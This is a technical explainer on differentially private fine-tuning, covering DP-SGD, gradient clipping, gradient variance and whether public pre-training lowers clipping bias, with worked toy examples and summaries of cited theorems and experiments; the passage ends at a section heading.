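# Public pre-training and gradient variance in differentially private fine-tuning

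## What is private fine-tuning, and what is gradient variance?

Private fine-tuning adapts a machine-learning model to sensitive data, such as medical records or private messages, while limiting what the finished model can reveal about any single record. Developers first train the model on public data in the ordinary way. They then train it on the sensitive data with a modified algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. The cap and the noise both reduce accuracy, but training on public data first recovers much of the loss. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) tabulates results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Among those results, the best model without public data classifies 82.5%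 of test images correctly, and the best model with public data classifies 96.7% correctly under a much stricter privacy guarantee.

It is less clear why public pre-training helps so much. One explanation is based on gradient variance, which measures how much the corrections computed from individual training examples differ from one another.

### The privacy guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a single extra record, and run the same procedure M on each. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

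Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a machine-learning model, M is the whole training run and its output is the trained weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Either dataset can be D, so the inequality holds in both directions.

At ε = 0, the output could not depend on the data at all. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 means that one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which sounds like very little protection. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) reports that ε usually goes up to 10 in deep learning but normally stays below 1 for simple database statistics. The larger values are partly defensible because the guarantee covers the worst case. It holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, whereas *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et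 al., 2025) observes that a real attacker often sees only the one released output.

The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break the ε bound. It has to be well below one divided by the number of records, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen record in full would count as private. A record can be defined as one photograph, for example, or as everything one user has contributed. The same ε protects a user with many photographs much less under the first definition.

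### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights w to reduce a loss function f(w; x), which measures how badly the model does on example x. The gradient ∇f(w; x) is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. At each step, stochastic gradient descent averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

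Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version its standard form. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch from the N private records, including each record independently with probability B/N, so that B is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each example separately. These are the per-sample gradients.
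3. Clip each one: if its length ‖g‖ exceeds a threshold C, scale it down to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B.
6. Multiply the result by a learning rate and subtract it from the weights.

Suppose a model has two weights, currently at (2, 1), and a batch has three examples. Let C = 1, σ = 1 and the learning rate be 0.5. The per-sample gradients are (3, 4), (0.6, −0.8) and (0, −0.5), with lengths 5, 1 and 0.5. Only the first length exceeds C, so clipping shortens that gradient to (0.6, 0.8). The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, −0.5). If the noise is (−0.3, 0.8), the noisy sum is (0.9, 0.3). Dividing by the batch size gives (0.3, 0.1), and multiplying by the learning rate gives a step of (0.15, 0.05). Subtracting this step moves the weights to (1.85, 0.95).

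Without privacy, the average gradient would have been (1.2, 0.9). Before any noise was added, clipping changed it to (0.4, −0.17), which is much shorter and points about 59 degrees away from the original. The error in direction comes entirely from the one long gradient, which dominated the true average and which clipping shortened by four fifths. If such errors don't cancel over many batches, they produce clipping bias, a systematic difference between the average of the clipped gradients and the true average gradient.

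With clipping, adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. Without it, removing the first example would have changed the sum by 5. The noise has size σC, so it grows in proportion to the largest possible change, and the strength of the guarantee depends on σ and not on C. The guarantee also depends on how often the algorithm uses the data. Each of the T steps leaks a little information, and a calculation called privacy accounting adds up the leaks. In an example from Abadi and colleagues, 10,000 steps on batches of 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, give ε = 1.26 by their accounting method. The best general theorem available before it gave a weaker guarantee of ε = 9.34 for the same run.

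Raising C reduces the distortion but adds noise. With C = 5, none of the three gradients would be clipped, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 5 in each coordinate, which is more than the length of the summed gradient (3.6, 2.7), 4.5. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients, which is 1 in the example. This clips about half of the gradients by design.

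### Gradient variance

Write F(w) for the average loss over the whole dataset. Its gradient ∇F(w) is the average of all the per-sample gradients. The gradient variance at w is the mean squared distance between the two:

τ² = E‖∇f(w; x) − ∇F(w)‖²,

where the expectation E runs over an example x drawn at random from the data. Xiao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory to Instruct Differentially-Private Learning via Clipping Bias Reduction*, call this quantity the sampling noise of the stochastic gradient. In their theorems τ² is a ceiling that has to hold at every w, whereas an experiment measures the value at one particular w. Both uses are common.

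If the three examples above are the whole dataset, the squared distances of their gradients from the average, (1.2, 0.9), are 12.85, 3.25 and 3.40. The mean of these is τ² = 6.5, so τ is about 2.55. This value depends on the scale of the loss, since multiplying the loss by ten would also multiply τ by ten. Dividing τ by the length of the average gradient, here 1.5, removes that dependence and gives the relative gradient variance, about 1.7. A typical example's gradient therefore differs from the average gradient by about 1.7 times the average's length.

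Gradient variance remains after training converges. At a minimum of F, the average gradient is zero because the individual gradients cancel. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) point out in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that the expected length of the individual gradients generally does not go to zero there. A clipping threshold that is too small therefore keeps distorting the update even where the model should stop changing.

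τ² is the variance of individual gradients, which is easy to confuse with the variance of the batch average. The latter is roughly τ²/B when the examples are independent draws, so a developer can make it as small as the hardware allows by using bigger batches. But DP-SGD clips each gradient before averaging, so the batch size B doesn't affect the spread of the gradients being clipped. Likewise, the error bound for DP-SGD that Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) prove in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* has a term that shrinks as the batch grows and a separate clipping-bias term that does not.

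Xiao and colleagues tried averaging small groups of p gradients before clipping, which lowers the variance to τ²/p, but found no improvement at equal privacy. Clipping distorted the gradients less, but each record had a larger share in the update, so the noise had to grow roughly in proportion to p to keep the same privacy guarantee.

The privacy noise has a variance too, and this one has nothing to do with the data. After the division by B it comes to dσ²C²/B², summed over all d weights of the model. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, split the randomness of a private update into these two sources. With s for the average factor by which clipping shrinks a gradient, their decomposition amounts to

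total variance ≈ s²τ²/B + dσ²C²/B².

Doubling the batch halves the first term and, at a fixed σ, quarters the second. The formula treats clipping as one uniform shrinkage, so it leaves out clipping bias. The factor d is a problem for large models because the second term grows with the number of weights. A ResNet20, a small image network that Xiao and colleagues use, has about 270,000 weights. With σ = 1, the noise vector is about 520 times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. The clipped gradients in a batch of 2,000 could add up to at most 2,000 times that maximum, and only if they all pointed the same way.

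From here on, C is the clipping threshold, τ² the gradient variance, σ the noise multiplier, B the batch size, T the number of steps and d the number of weights. Notation varies between papers. The most confusing symbol is σ², which describes the variance of the gradients in some papers and the privacy noise in others.

| Source | Clipping threshold | Gradient variance | Privacy noise | Batch size |
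|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abadi and colleagues | C | no symbol | standard deviation σC, added to the sum | L |
| Koloskova and colleagues | c | σ² | total variance σ_DP², added to the average | B |
| Xiao and colleagues | c | at most τ² | standard deviation cσ, after division by the batch size | nq |
| Bu and colleagues | R, usually fixed at 1 | covariance matrix Σ | standard deviation σ, added to the sum | B |
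| van Dijk and Nguyen | C | no symbol | standard deviation 2Cσ, added to the sum | m |

The last row has an extra 2 because, when every batch has the same size, exchanging one record removes one clipped gradient from the sum and adds another, so the sum can change by 2C. Random batch sizes, as in the first step of the list above, avoid this.

### Public first, private second

The first stage trains the model on public data in the ordinary way, without clipping or noise, and produces weights w₀. The second stage runs DP-SGD on the private data, starting from w₀, usually after replacing the model's last layer because the new task has different labels. Some developers then train every weight. Others freeze the pre-trained layers and train only the new output layer, a method called linear probing. This greatly reduces d, the number of trained weights, and therefore the total amount of noise.

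Pre-training on public data dates back to the introduction of DP-SGD in its present form. Abadi and colleagues treated CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10 but with different images and a hundred different classes, as public. They trained a small network on it, kept its convolutional layers (the early ones, which detect visual patterns), and privately trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10. Public data doesn't need labels. One of the CIFAR-10 results that Bao and Bindschaedler tabulate comes from pre-training on unlabelled images from ImageNet, a much larger photo collection.

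The public stage uses none of the privacy budget. The definition of differential privacy compares two runs whose private datasets differ in one record. Both runs start from the same weights w₀, which were computed without private data, and the privacy bound on each step of DP-SGD holds for any starting weights. So ε and δ are the same whether w₀ is random or pre-trained on a billion public images.

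The privacy guarantees cover only the private records. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect people whose data was used in public pre-training, and a private record that also appears in the public set has already lost the protection DP-SGD would have given it. Bu and colleagues note that models can memorise and reproduce copyrighted text, faces, addresses and phone numbers from web data that developers treated as safe. Developers normally look for pre-training data that closely resembles the private data, but the closer the resemblance, the harder it is to believe that only the private data is sensitive.

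### The explanation as a chain of three claims

The variance explanation of why this pipeline works has three links:

1. Public pre-training lowers the gradient variance that DP-SGD meets on the private data.
2. Lower gradient variance means less clipping bias.
3. Less clipping bias means better private models.

The second link is the easiest to see in the toy example. If we replace the three gradients with three copies of their average, (1.2, 0.9), the variance is zero. Each copy has length 1.5, so clipping shortens all of them to (0.8, 0.6), and their average still points in the right direction. A larger learning rate can make up for the lost length, although it also enlarges the noise, but no learning rate could have corrected the 59-degree error that clipping caused with the original gradients.

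However, it matters whether the absolute or the relative gradient variance falls. Suppose pre-training made every gradient in the original batch ten times smaller and changed nothing else. Then τ would drop from 2.55 to 0.255, and clipping at C = 1 would do no harm, because no gradient would reach the threshold. But the noise would stay the same size while the signal became one tenth as long. A sensible developer would lower C to 0.1 to reduce the noise, and the 59-degree error would return. The relative gradient variance would still be 1.7, which reflects the lack of improvement. Evidence for the first link therefore has to show more than small gradients, since almost any model that already fits its data fairly well can be expected to have them.

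Researchers disagree about the third link. Xiao and colleagues argue that clipping bias, rather than noise, can account for most of the accuracy that private training loses. Bu and colleagues compared ordinary SGD with SGD that clips but adds no noise, and found that the two converged at almost the same speed, which suggests that reducing the bias would help little.

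## Why does gradient variance limit training with clipped gradients?

The second of the three links has the most mathematical support. Clipped gradients can cancel out at points where the unclipped gradients do not, and these points can be further from a minimum when the gradients differ more from one another.

### Two examples that cancel

Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of two examples and a model with a single weight, w. The loss is (w − 1)² on one example and (w + 3)² on the other, so the average loss is lowest at w = −1, halfway between the minima of the two losses.

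Suppose training starts at w = 0. The two gradients there are −2 and 6, with an average of 2, so ordinary gradient descent would move w down towards −1. Normalising the gradients, which means rescaling each one to length 1, turns them into −1 and 1. These add up to zero, and w stays where it is. (Clipping at C = 1 has the same effect here, since both gradients are longer than 1.)

The same thing happens anywhere between −3 and 1, because the two gradients point in opposite directions throughout that range. Just below w = 1, normalised training makes no progress even though the average gradient, 2w + 2, is almost 4. If each batch held one random example instead of both, w would jump back and forth but would not tend to drift towards the minimum.

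That limit of 4 is τ, because the gradients 2w − 2 and 2w + 6 each differ from their average by 4 for every w. More generally, examples at a and b have gradients 2(w − a) and 2(w − b), which average 2w − a − b. Each gradient differs from this average by |a − b|, so τ = |a − b|. The size of the average gradient also approaches |a − b| as w approaches either end of the standstill, a or b. Training can therefore stall with an average gradient of up to τ, and moving the two examples closer together lowers this limit in proportion.

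Raising the clipping threshold C shrinks the region where the two clipped gradients cancel and training stalls. Clipping leaves gradients shorter than C unchanged, so the region ends where the smaller of the two gradients drops below C. In the example, it runs from −3 + C/2 to 1 − C/2, and the average unclipped gradient inside it is at most 4 − C in magnitude. At C = 4, the region contains only the true minimum.

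When the data are skewed, clipping can move training away from the minimum, which is worse than stalling. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with three data points whose losses are ½(w − a)², where a is −3 for two of them and 9 for the third. The average loss is lowest at w = 1, where the gradients 4, 4 and −8 cancel. Clipping at C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, which don't cancel, so training leaves the minimum even if it starts there. It settles at w = −2.5, where the true average gradient is still −3.5. With a small threshold, every data point has about the same influence however far away it is, so training ends up near the median of the data (−3) instead of the mean (1).

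### A bound for normalised gradients

Xiao and colleagues prove that the gradient variance limits the damage for a much larger class of losses. Their first theorem covers a version of DP-SGD that normalises every gradient. It assumes that the gradient variance is at most τ² at every w, and that the loss is β-smooth: moving the weights by some distance changes the average gradient by at most β times that distance. With a suitable learning rate, T steps then give

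E[min ‖∇F(w)‖] ≤ √(32βF(w₀)(2 + σ²d)/T) + 15τ.

The left side is the smallest average gradient during training, in expectation, and it would be zero at a minimum. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss for a neural network, so the theorem describes how far training can progress and isn't directly about accuracy.

The first term on the right combines the ordinary optimisation error with the error from the privacy noise. It grows with the curvature limit β and the starting loss F(w₀), and shrinks as the number of steps increases. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate after division by the batch size, so σ²d is the expected squared length of the noise vector. For the ResNet20 from the previous section, with 270,000 weights, a batch of 2,000 and noise of standard deviation 1 on the sum, σ²d is about 0.07, which is small compared with the 2. With the same noise and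 batch size, σ²d would be 25 for a model with 100 million weights.

For a fixed privacy guarantee, training for more steps doesn't reduce the noise term σ²d/T, because σ has to grow roughly with √T. More private records or a larger ε would reduce it. The second term, 15τ, is the clipping bias. It doesn't depend on the number of steps, the number of records or ε, so changing them can't bring the convergence bound below 15τ.

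The factor of 15 is much too large to predict where training will stop. In the two-example case, 15τ is 60, but the actual limit is 4. The theorem guarantees that training reaches a point where the average gradient is at most 15τ, but any point with a relative gradient variance above 1/15 already meets that condition. The batch of three gradients in the previous section had a relative gradient variance of 1.7, so the theorem does not guarantee any progress from there. It does provide a scaling law, in which halving τ halves the floor.

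A second theorem covers standard clipping. Its bound is more complicated because it depends on the share of gradients shorter than C at each step. When C is so large that nearly all gradients keep their length, a noise term proportional to C replaces the bias. When C is small enough to shorten a sizeable share of them, the remaining error is again of the order of τ. If C is below 4τ and every gradient is shortened, the inequality is uninformative because its left side is negative. But clipping is then the same as normalising and multiplying by C, so the first theorem covers this case.

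### How low the floor can go

An upper bound leaves open whether clipped training usually does much better. Koloskova and colleagues settle this for the worst case. They prove that clipped SGD brings the average gradient down to about

min{τ, τ²/C},

and that nobody can improve on this by more than a constant factor without assuming more about the data.

The floor is τ when the clipping threshold C is below τ, and τ²/C when C is above τ. At C = 1, lowering τ from 4 to 2 lowers the floor from 4 to 2, but lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.06. So the same proportional cut in variance lowers the floor by a larger factor once most gradients fit under the threshold.

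The τ²/C comes from a bound on the clipping bias. Clipping shortens a gradient g by ‖g‖ − C if it is longer than C and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so it removes at most ‖g‖²/C. The mean of ‖g‖² over the data is τ² + ‖∇F‖², so the clipping bias is at most (τ² + ‖∇F‖²)/C. Near a minimum, ∇F is close to zero, which leaves τ²/C. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general form of this inequality, in which the clipping region can be an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

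Koloskova and colleagues construct datasets on which training with clipped gradients cannot reach the minimum of the average loss. In one, about one example in fifteen has the loss ½(w + 4τ)², and the rest have ½w². The gradient variance is τ², and the average loss is lowest at w = −0.27τ. With a clipping threshold of C = τ, clipping shrinks the rare examples' gradients so much that training settles at w = −0.07τ, where the average gradient is still 0.2τ. For every threshold up to 2τ, the remaining gradient is at least τ/12. For larger thresholds, they keep the variance the same by making the rare examples both more extreme and rarer, and the remaining gradient is at least τ²/(6C).

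The outliers in this construction move farther out as C grows, but for any fixed dataset, the bias disappears at some threshold. Mukherjee and Liu (2026) show in *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Clipping* that if C exceeds the largest distance between any single gradient and the average gradient, at every w, then the expected clipped gradient always points at least partly in the direction of the average gradient. With step sizes that shrink over time, the smallest average gradient norm reached so far tends to zero despite the added noise. Private training can't easily use this result, because one unusual record can make the required threshold huge, and the noise grows with the threshold. The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many steps, and each step uses up more of the privacy budget.

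For DP-SGD itself, the bound concerns the squared norm of the average gradient. Up to constant factors, it is

min{τ², τ⁴/C²} + ηβτ²/B + (ηβV + η²β²V²/C²) + (Δ/(ηT) + Δ²/(η²T²C²)),

where η is the learning rate, V the total variance of the privacy noise in one step, and Δ the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The noise terms are in the form in which Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, restate the result. The second term comes from random batches, the first bracket from the privacy noise and the second bracket from the distance still to travel. All of these depend on the learning rate, so a developer can trade them off against one another. The first term contains only τ and C.

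### Whether a better start lowers the floor

In the bounds of Xiao and colleagues and of Koloskova and colleagues, τ² is an upper limit on the gradient variance across all weights w. If a developer fine-tunes all the weights, pre-training changes the starting point w₀ but not the private data, the architecture or the loss function, so the highest variance over all w stays the same. Taken literally, the theorems therefore give a pre-trained model and a randomly initialized one the same floor, which is awkward for the pre-training explanation.

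Linear probing avoids this problem because the loss is then a function of only the output layer's weights, with its own τ. Better features can lower this τ everywhere.

For full fine-tuning, the explanation needs a local version of the theorems. The proofs apply the variance ceiling step by step, so they should need it only at the weights that training visits. A better start then lowers the floor if training begins in a region of low variance and stays there. Vatan Khah and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) prove a theorem of roughly this kind for a batch size of one. It requires the ceiling only at weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2Δ, plus a thin margin around them. A lower starting loss shrinks this region, so the highest variance inside it cannot rise. For large thresholds, the leading term of their floor on the squared gradient is √(βΔ)τ²/C, so cutting Δ to a quarter would halve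 this term even if τ didn't change. However, this is an upper bound, and Koloskova and colleagues' floor has no such dependence on Δ, so the dependence may partly result from the method of proof.

Earlier guarantees that hold with high probability for a single run, not just on average, typically needed a clipping threshold that rises with the number of steps. In DP-SGD, the noise would have to rise with the threshold. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026), which finds that clipping individual gradients can improve non-private training when a few gradients are extremely large, also relies on a rising threshold in its theory. Vatan Khah and colleagues allow any fixed threshold and even infinite variance. In exchange, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of a solution, so the floor remains.

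Training may not stay in a low-variance region. The privacy noise pushes the weights in random directions at every step, and in a standstill like that in the two-example problem, nothing pulls them back. In the three-example problem, clipping itself moves the weight away from a perfect start. Clipping also seems to raise the variance as training proceeds. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with clipping but without noise, the per-sample gradients spread out more than in ordinary training. Some shrank almost to zero because the model already fitted those images, while others stayed very large.

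A good starting point can help without changing the gradient variance. In the two-example problem, τ is 4 everywhere, but a run that starts at w = −0.9 stalls with an average gradient of 0.2, while one that starts at 0.9 stalls with 3.8. Lowering the starting loss F(w₀) also helps in the theorem of Xiao and colleagues, where cutting it to a quarter halves the first term of the bound regardless of τ. This benefit is largest when the developer reuses the whole model for the new task. If the developer attaches a new output layer that starts at zero, the model at first gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes the loss starts at ln 10 ≈ 2.3, however good the features are.

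### Experiments that change the variance

The bias from clipping is easiest to measure in experiments without privacy noise, where clipping is the only difference from ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 without this noise. Ordinary SGD classified 100% of the training images correctly within 250 passes over the data, while SGD with clipping at C = 1 reached 76.2% after 1,000 passes. They chose the learning-rate schedules carefully, so slow progress is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Training accuracy is a fair test of optimisation but a weaker guide to performance on new images.

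Their ResNet20 runs on CIFAR-10 also fit the theory. They compared clipping thresholds of 10 and 1, both of which were mostly below the norms of three quarters of the gradients. Clipping hurt in both cases, but the final models were about equally good. This is expected for thresholds C below τ, because the floor min{τ, τ²/C} then equals τ and doesn't depend on C.

Xiao and colleagues varied τ directly by averaging groups of 4 or 10 gradients before clipping at C = 1. Averaging 4 gradients should halve τ, but τ fell by more than half because weaker clipping bias also kept the gradients from spreading out during training. Groups of 4 nearly closed the accuracy gap with ordinary SGD on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence for the second link because the network, data and threshold stayed the same.

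They then added a fixed amount of noise to each coordinate, using groups of 10, and increased the network size from 270,000 weights to 657,000. Accuracy kept improving with size, although the total noise grew and the clipped gradients could not get any longer. Partly because of this result, they think clipping bias reduces accuracy more than noise does. However, these runs weren't properly private. When the researchers added the extra noise that averaging requires, with ε = 4 in every case, the advantage of averaging disappeared. Pre-training would not require this extra noise, since the public stage uses no privacy budget. If it lowers the variance as much as averaging does, the developer keeps the gain in accuracy.

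The noise added in differentially private training averages out to zero, so all of the bias in the gradient comes from clipping. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (Knolle, Dorfman and colleagues, 2023) reduces this bias by adding a penalty on the length of each per-sample gradient to the loss, which steers training towards weights where fewer gradients exceed the clipping threshold C. To limit the computation, the method takes a small step uphill on each example's loss and uses the gradient at the new point. On CIFAR-10, the measured bias fell substantially, and accuracy rose from 67.1% to 68.2% at ε = 2 and from 78.6% to 79.7% at ε = 10. On ImageNet32, a downsampled version of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 15.0% to 20.7% at ε = 10, but in a single training run. The penalty also favours flatter regions of the loss, where noise does less harm, so the reduced bias may not explain all of the improvement.

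### When the errors cancel

Gradient variance can be large without causing a large bias, because the errors that clipping introduces in different gradients can cancel. Chen and colleagues show that this happens when the gradients are distributed symmetrically around their average, ∇F. Each gradient ∇F + ξ then has an equally likely mirror image, ∇F − ξ. If one of the two points against ∇F, it is the shorter one, and it is still no longer than the other after clipping. The sum of the two clipped gradients therefore never points against ∇F, whatever the clipping threshold.

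Symmetry can keep training from moving backwards, but it is not enough to ensure progress. The progress guaranteed by Chen and colleagues' theorem is proportional to the share of examples whose gradients lie within C/4 of the average. In the two-example problem, the gradients are perfectly symmetric, but they lie 4 away from the average. With C = 1, neither is close enough, so the theorem guarantees no progress, and training makes none. The size of the deviations therefore still matters, but mainly through how many gradients lie close to the average. A few enormous gradients raise τ a great deal but do little harm as long as they are balanced and many other gradients lie close to the average.

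Some asymmetric distributions are also harmless. Chen and colleagues describe a mixture in which the model already fits most examples, so their gradients scatter evenly around zero, while the gradients of the remaining examples scatter evenly around a useful direction. The first group's gradients cancel out, so the model still moves in the useful direction. The gradients of a good pre-trained model might well follow this pattern, but Chen and colleagues describe it only as a mathematical possibility and did not look for it in pre-trained models.

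Chen and colleagues privately trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and plotted projections of the gradients onto random planes. The plots were clearly lopsided before training and became increasingly symmetric during it. If this holds generally, pre-training could help by skipping the lopsided phase, whether or not it lowers τ. But these plots are a weak test of symmetry, because random two-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look round and symmetric even when the data are not. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking symmetry in all dimensions is generally intractable.

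The later results of Xiao and colleagues are evidence against the idea that symmetry makes clipping harmless in practice. If gradients were perfectly balanced and enough of them were near the average, clipping would only slow training down, which would not easily explain why a ResNet32 was still stuck at 76.2% after 1,000 passes. Their averaging experiment can't show whether variance or asymmetry is responsible, because an average of 4 gradients has lower variance and is also more symmetrically distributed than a single gradient.

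Chen and colleagues also propose creating the missing symmetry by adding random noise to each gradient before clipping it. With noise of size k per coordinate, the bias falls in proportion to τ²/k². This works on their test problems, which have at most ten dimensions. In a network with 270,000 weights, however, the noise vector would be about 520k long, and the theorem guarantees progress only to the extent that this vector stays shorter than C/4. k would therefore have to be so small that the noise could hardly smooth out anything.

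### Correcting the bias

Another option is to let clipping distort the gradients and to repair the damage afterwards. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private SGD Without Clipping Bias*, do this with error feedback, a technique from signal processing. Their algorithm, DiceSGD, keeps a running record e of everything that clipping has removed so far. At each step it:

1. clips the per-sample gradients at C₁ and averages them,
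2. clips the record e at C₂ and adds it to the average,
3. adds noise and updates the weights,
4. adds to e the difference between the true batch gradient and the noiseless update from the second step.

In the two-example problem, starting from w = 0 with both thresholds at 1, the clipped gradients cancel as before, so the first step leaves the weight at 0. The true average gradient was 2, so e becomes 2. In the second step, the algorithm clips e to 1 and uses it as the update, which moves the weight towards the minimum. Training can converge only where the true average gradient is zero, because e would keep changing anywhere else.

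Zhang and colleagues prove that the constant floor disappears for any choice of C₁ if C₂ is sufficiently larger. This doesn't conflict with the theorem of Koloskova and colleagues, because the proof makes stronger assumptions. It requires that the average gradient is bounded in size and that every individual gradient stays within a fixed distance of the average, although the developer needn't know these limits. Although e is never published, it contains unclipped information about individual records, through which each record can influence many later steps. The noise therefore has to be larger than in DP-SGD by a constant factor to give the same privacy.

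The method of Xu and colleagues is less ambitious. It clips less in directions in which gradients tend to be large and adds more noise there, while keeping the total noise the same. It estimates these directions from earlier noisy updates, which costs no additional privacy. Both groups tested their methods on pre-trained models, so the results give some idea of how much bias is left after pre-training:

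| Pre-trained model | Task | ε | DP-SGD | Corrected method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-small | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 95.2% | 97.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| ViT-small | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 79.0% | 86.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| SimCLRv2 | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 92.6% | 92.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | MNLI (text) | 8 | 80.4% | 80.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| RoBERTa-base | QNLI (text) | 8 | 85.8% | 86.3% | Xu and colleagues |

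The results with error feedback suggest that considerable bias remains after pre-training. Fine-tuning without privacy reached 92.0% on CIFAR-100. DP-SGD scored 13 points lower, and error feedback recovered 7.3 of those points despite using more noise. It also improved the language model GPT-2 at writing restaurant descriptions from data, raising its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written texts, from 56.8 to 62.6. The score without privacy was 70.4. The image models trained for only three passes over the data, with a choice of three learning rates, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

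Xu and colleagues' method improves the accuracy of pre-trained models by at most half a percentage point, and on the two text tasks the gains are within the variation between runs. Pre-training may have left little bias to remove, or the method may have removed little of the bias that remained. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the gradients before and after pre-training, because accuracy is consistent with both.

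## How can pre-training shrink the variance, and has the drop been measured?

Pre-training can lower gradient variance by making the model's errors smaller and by making the last layer's inputs more similar for examples of the same class. Both effects follow from the formula for the output layer's gradient. If all the errors shrink by the same factor, though, the gradients vary just as much relative to their average.

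### Error times features

The last layer of a neural network receives a feature vector h, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have computed from the input. Take a model that chooses between two classes, labelled 0 and 1. Its last layer multiplies h by a weight vector v and turns the resulting score, v·h, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v·h)) that the label y is 1. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score is p − y, and the derivative of the score with respect to v is h, so the chain rule gives

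∇f = (p − y) h,

the prediction error times the feature vector. If h has length 1 and the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the gradient has length 0.1. With more than two classes the error becomes a vector with one entry per class, but the gradient's length is still the length of the error times the length of the features.

Smaller errors therefore shorten every gradient. They also lower τ, which can't exceed the gradients' root-mean-square length because τ² equals the gradients' mean squared length minus the squared length of their average. The same effect occurs in all the earlier layers, because the error p − y multiplies their gradients too.

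The features determine the gradient's direction. Two examples of the same class have errors of the same sign, so their output-layer gradients align to the extent that their features align.

Training can reduce gradient variance without changing the relative gradient variance, as an invented dataset shows. Half of the examples are in class 1 with features (1, 0), and half are in class 0 with features (0, 1). An untrained output layer with v = 0 gives every example a probability of 0.5, so the gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Their average, (−0.25, 0.25), has length 0.354. Each gradient is also 0.354 away from that average, so the relative gradient variance is 1. If training reduces every error to 0.1, the average's length and each gradient's distance from it both fall to 0.071, so the relative variance is still 1.

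Now suppose the earlier layers are poor and extract no features shared by members of a class, so each of the 100 examples has its own feature direction at right angles to all the others. With errors of 0.5, the average gradient has length 0.05 and τ is 0.497, so the ratio of τ to that length is about 10.

| Features | Error | τ | Length of average gradient | Ratio | Length of average after normalising |
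|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per class | 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1 | 0.71 |
| One direction per class | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 separate directions | 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 separate directions | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.10 |

Better features hardly change τ here. It falls from 0.497 to 0.354, while the average gradient becomes seven times as long. An experiment that recorded only τ would miss most of the improvement. (The ratio can also fall below 1. If the two classes had opposite features, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), all the gradients would be identical and τ would be zero.)

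### Why the ratio matters for private training

Once gradients are normalised, small errors do not make the update larger, as the last column of the table shows, but shared features do. The sum of 100 normalised gradients has length 71 if gradients from the same class share a direction, and length 10 if each gradient has a separate direction. The privacy noise along that sum is equally strong in both cases, so the model with poor features would need a batch about seven times as large to get an equally clear signal.

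If the clipping threshold C stays fixed, smaller errors can lower the signal-to-noise ratio, because the gradients shrink and the noise does not. With C = 1 and one direction per class, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the sum of the gradients over a batch of 100 from 35 to 7. The developer therefore has to lower C as well.

In practice, the best threshold can be very small. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes private training for the phone keyboard SwiftKey. The developers first tried a range of thresholds without noise. Those below 0.001 made the model worse, while those above 0.1 improved it little and would have required more noise, so the developers chose 0.01.

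A fall in absolute variance still helps later in training. It matters more than the ratio for how small the average gradient can eventually become, because the floor from the previous section, min{τ, τ²/C}, depends on τ itself. In the invented dataset, with C equal to the gradient length, reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers this floor from 0.25 to 0.05, ignoring constants. The ratio matters more for whether training makes progress from its current point.

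Neither number fully measures the harm from clipping. In every row of the table the gradients have equal lengths, so clipping shortens them all by the same factor and doesn't turn their average, even at a ratio of 10. Clipping can turn the average only when the lengths differ. If the model with one direction per class has an error of 0.1 on class 1 and 0.5 on class 0, normalising gives the easy class too much weight and turns the average gradient by about 34 degrees. The update still improves the predictions for both classes, because their gradients are at right angles and can't cancel, unlike the opposing gradients in the two-example problem, where clipping led to a standstill.

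### A new output layer starts with large errors

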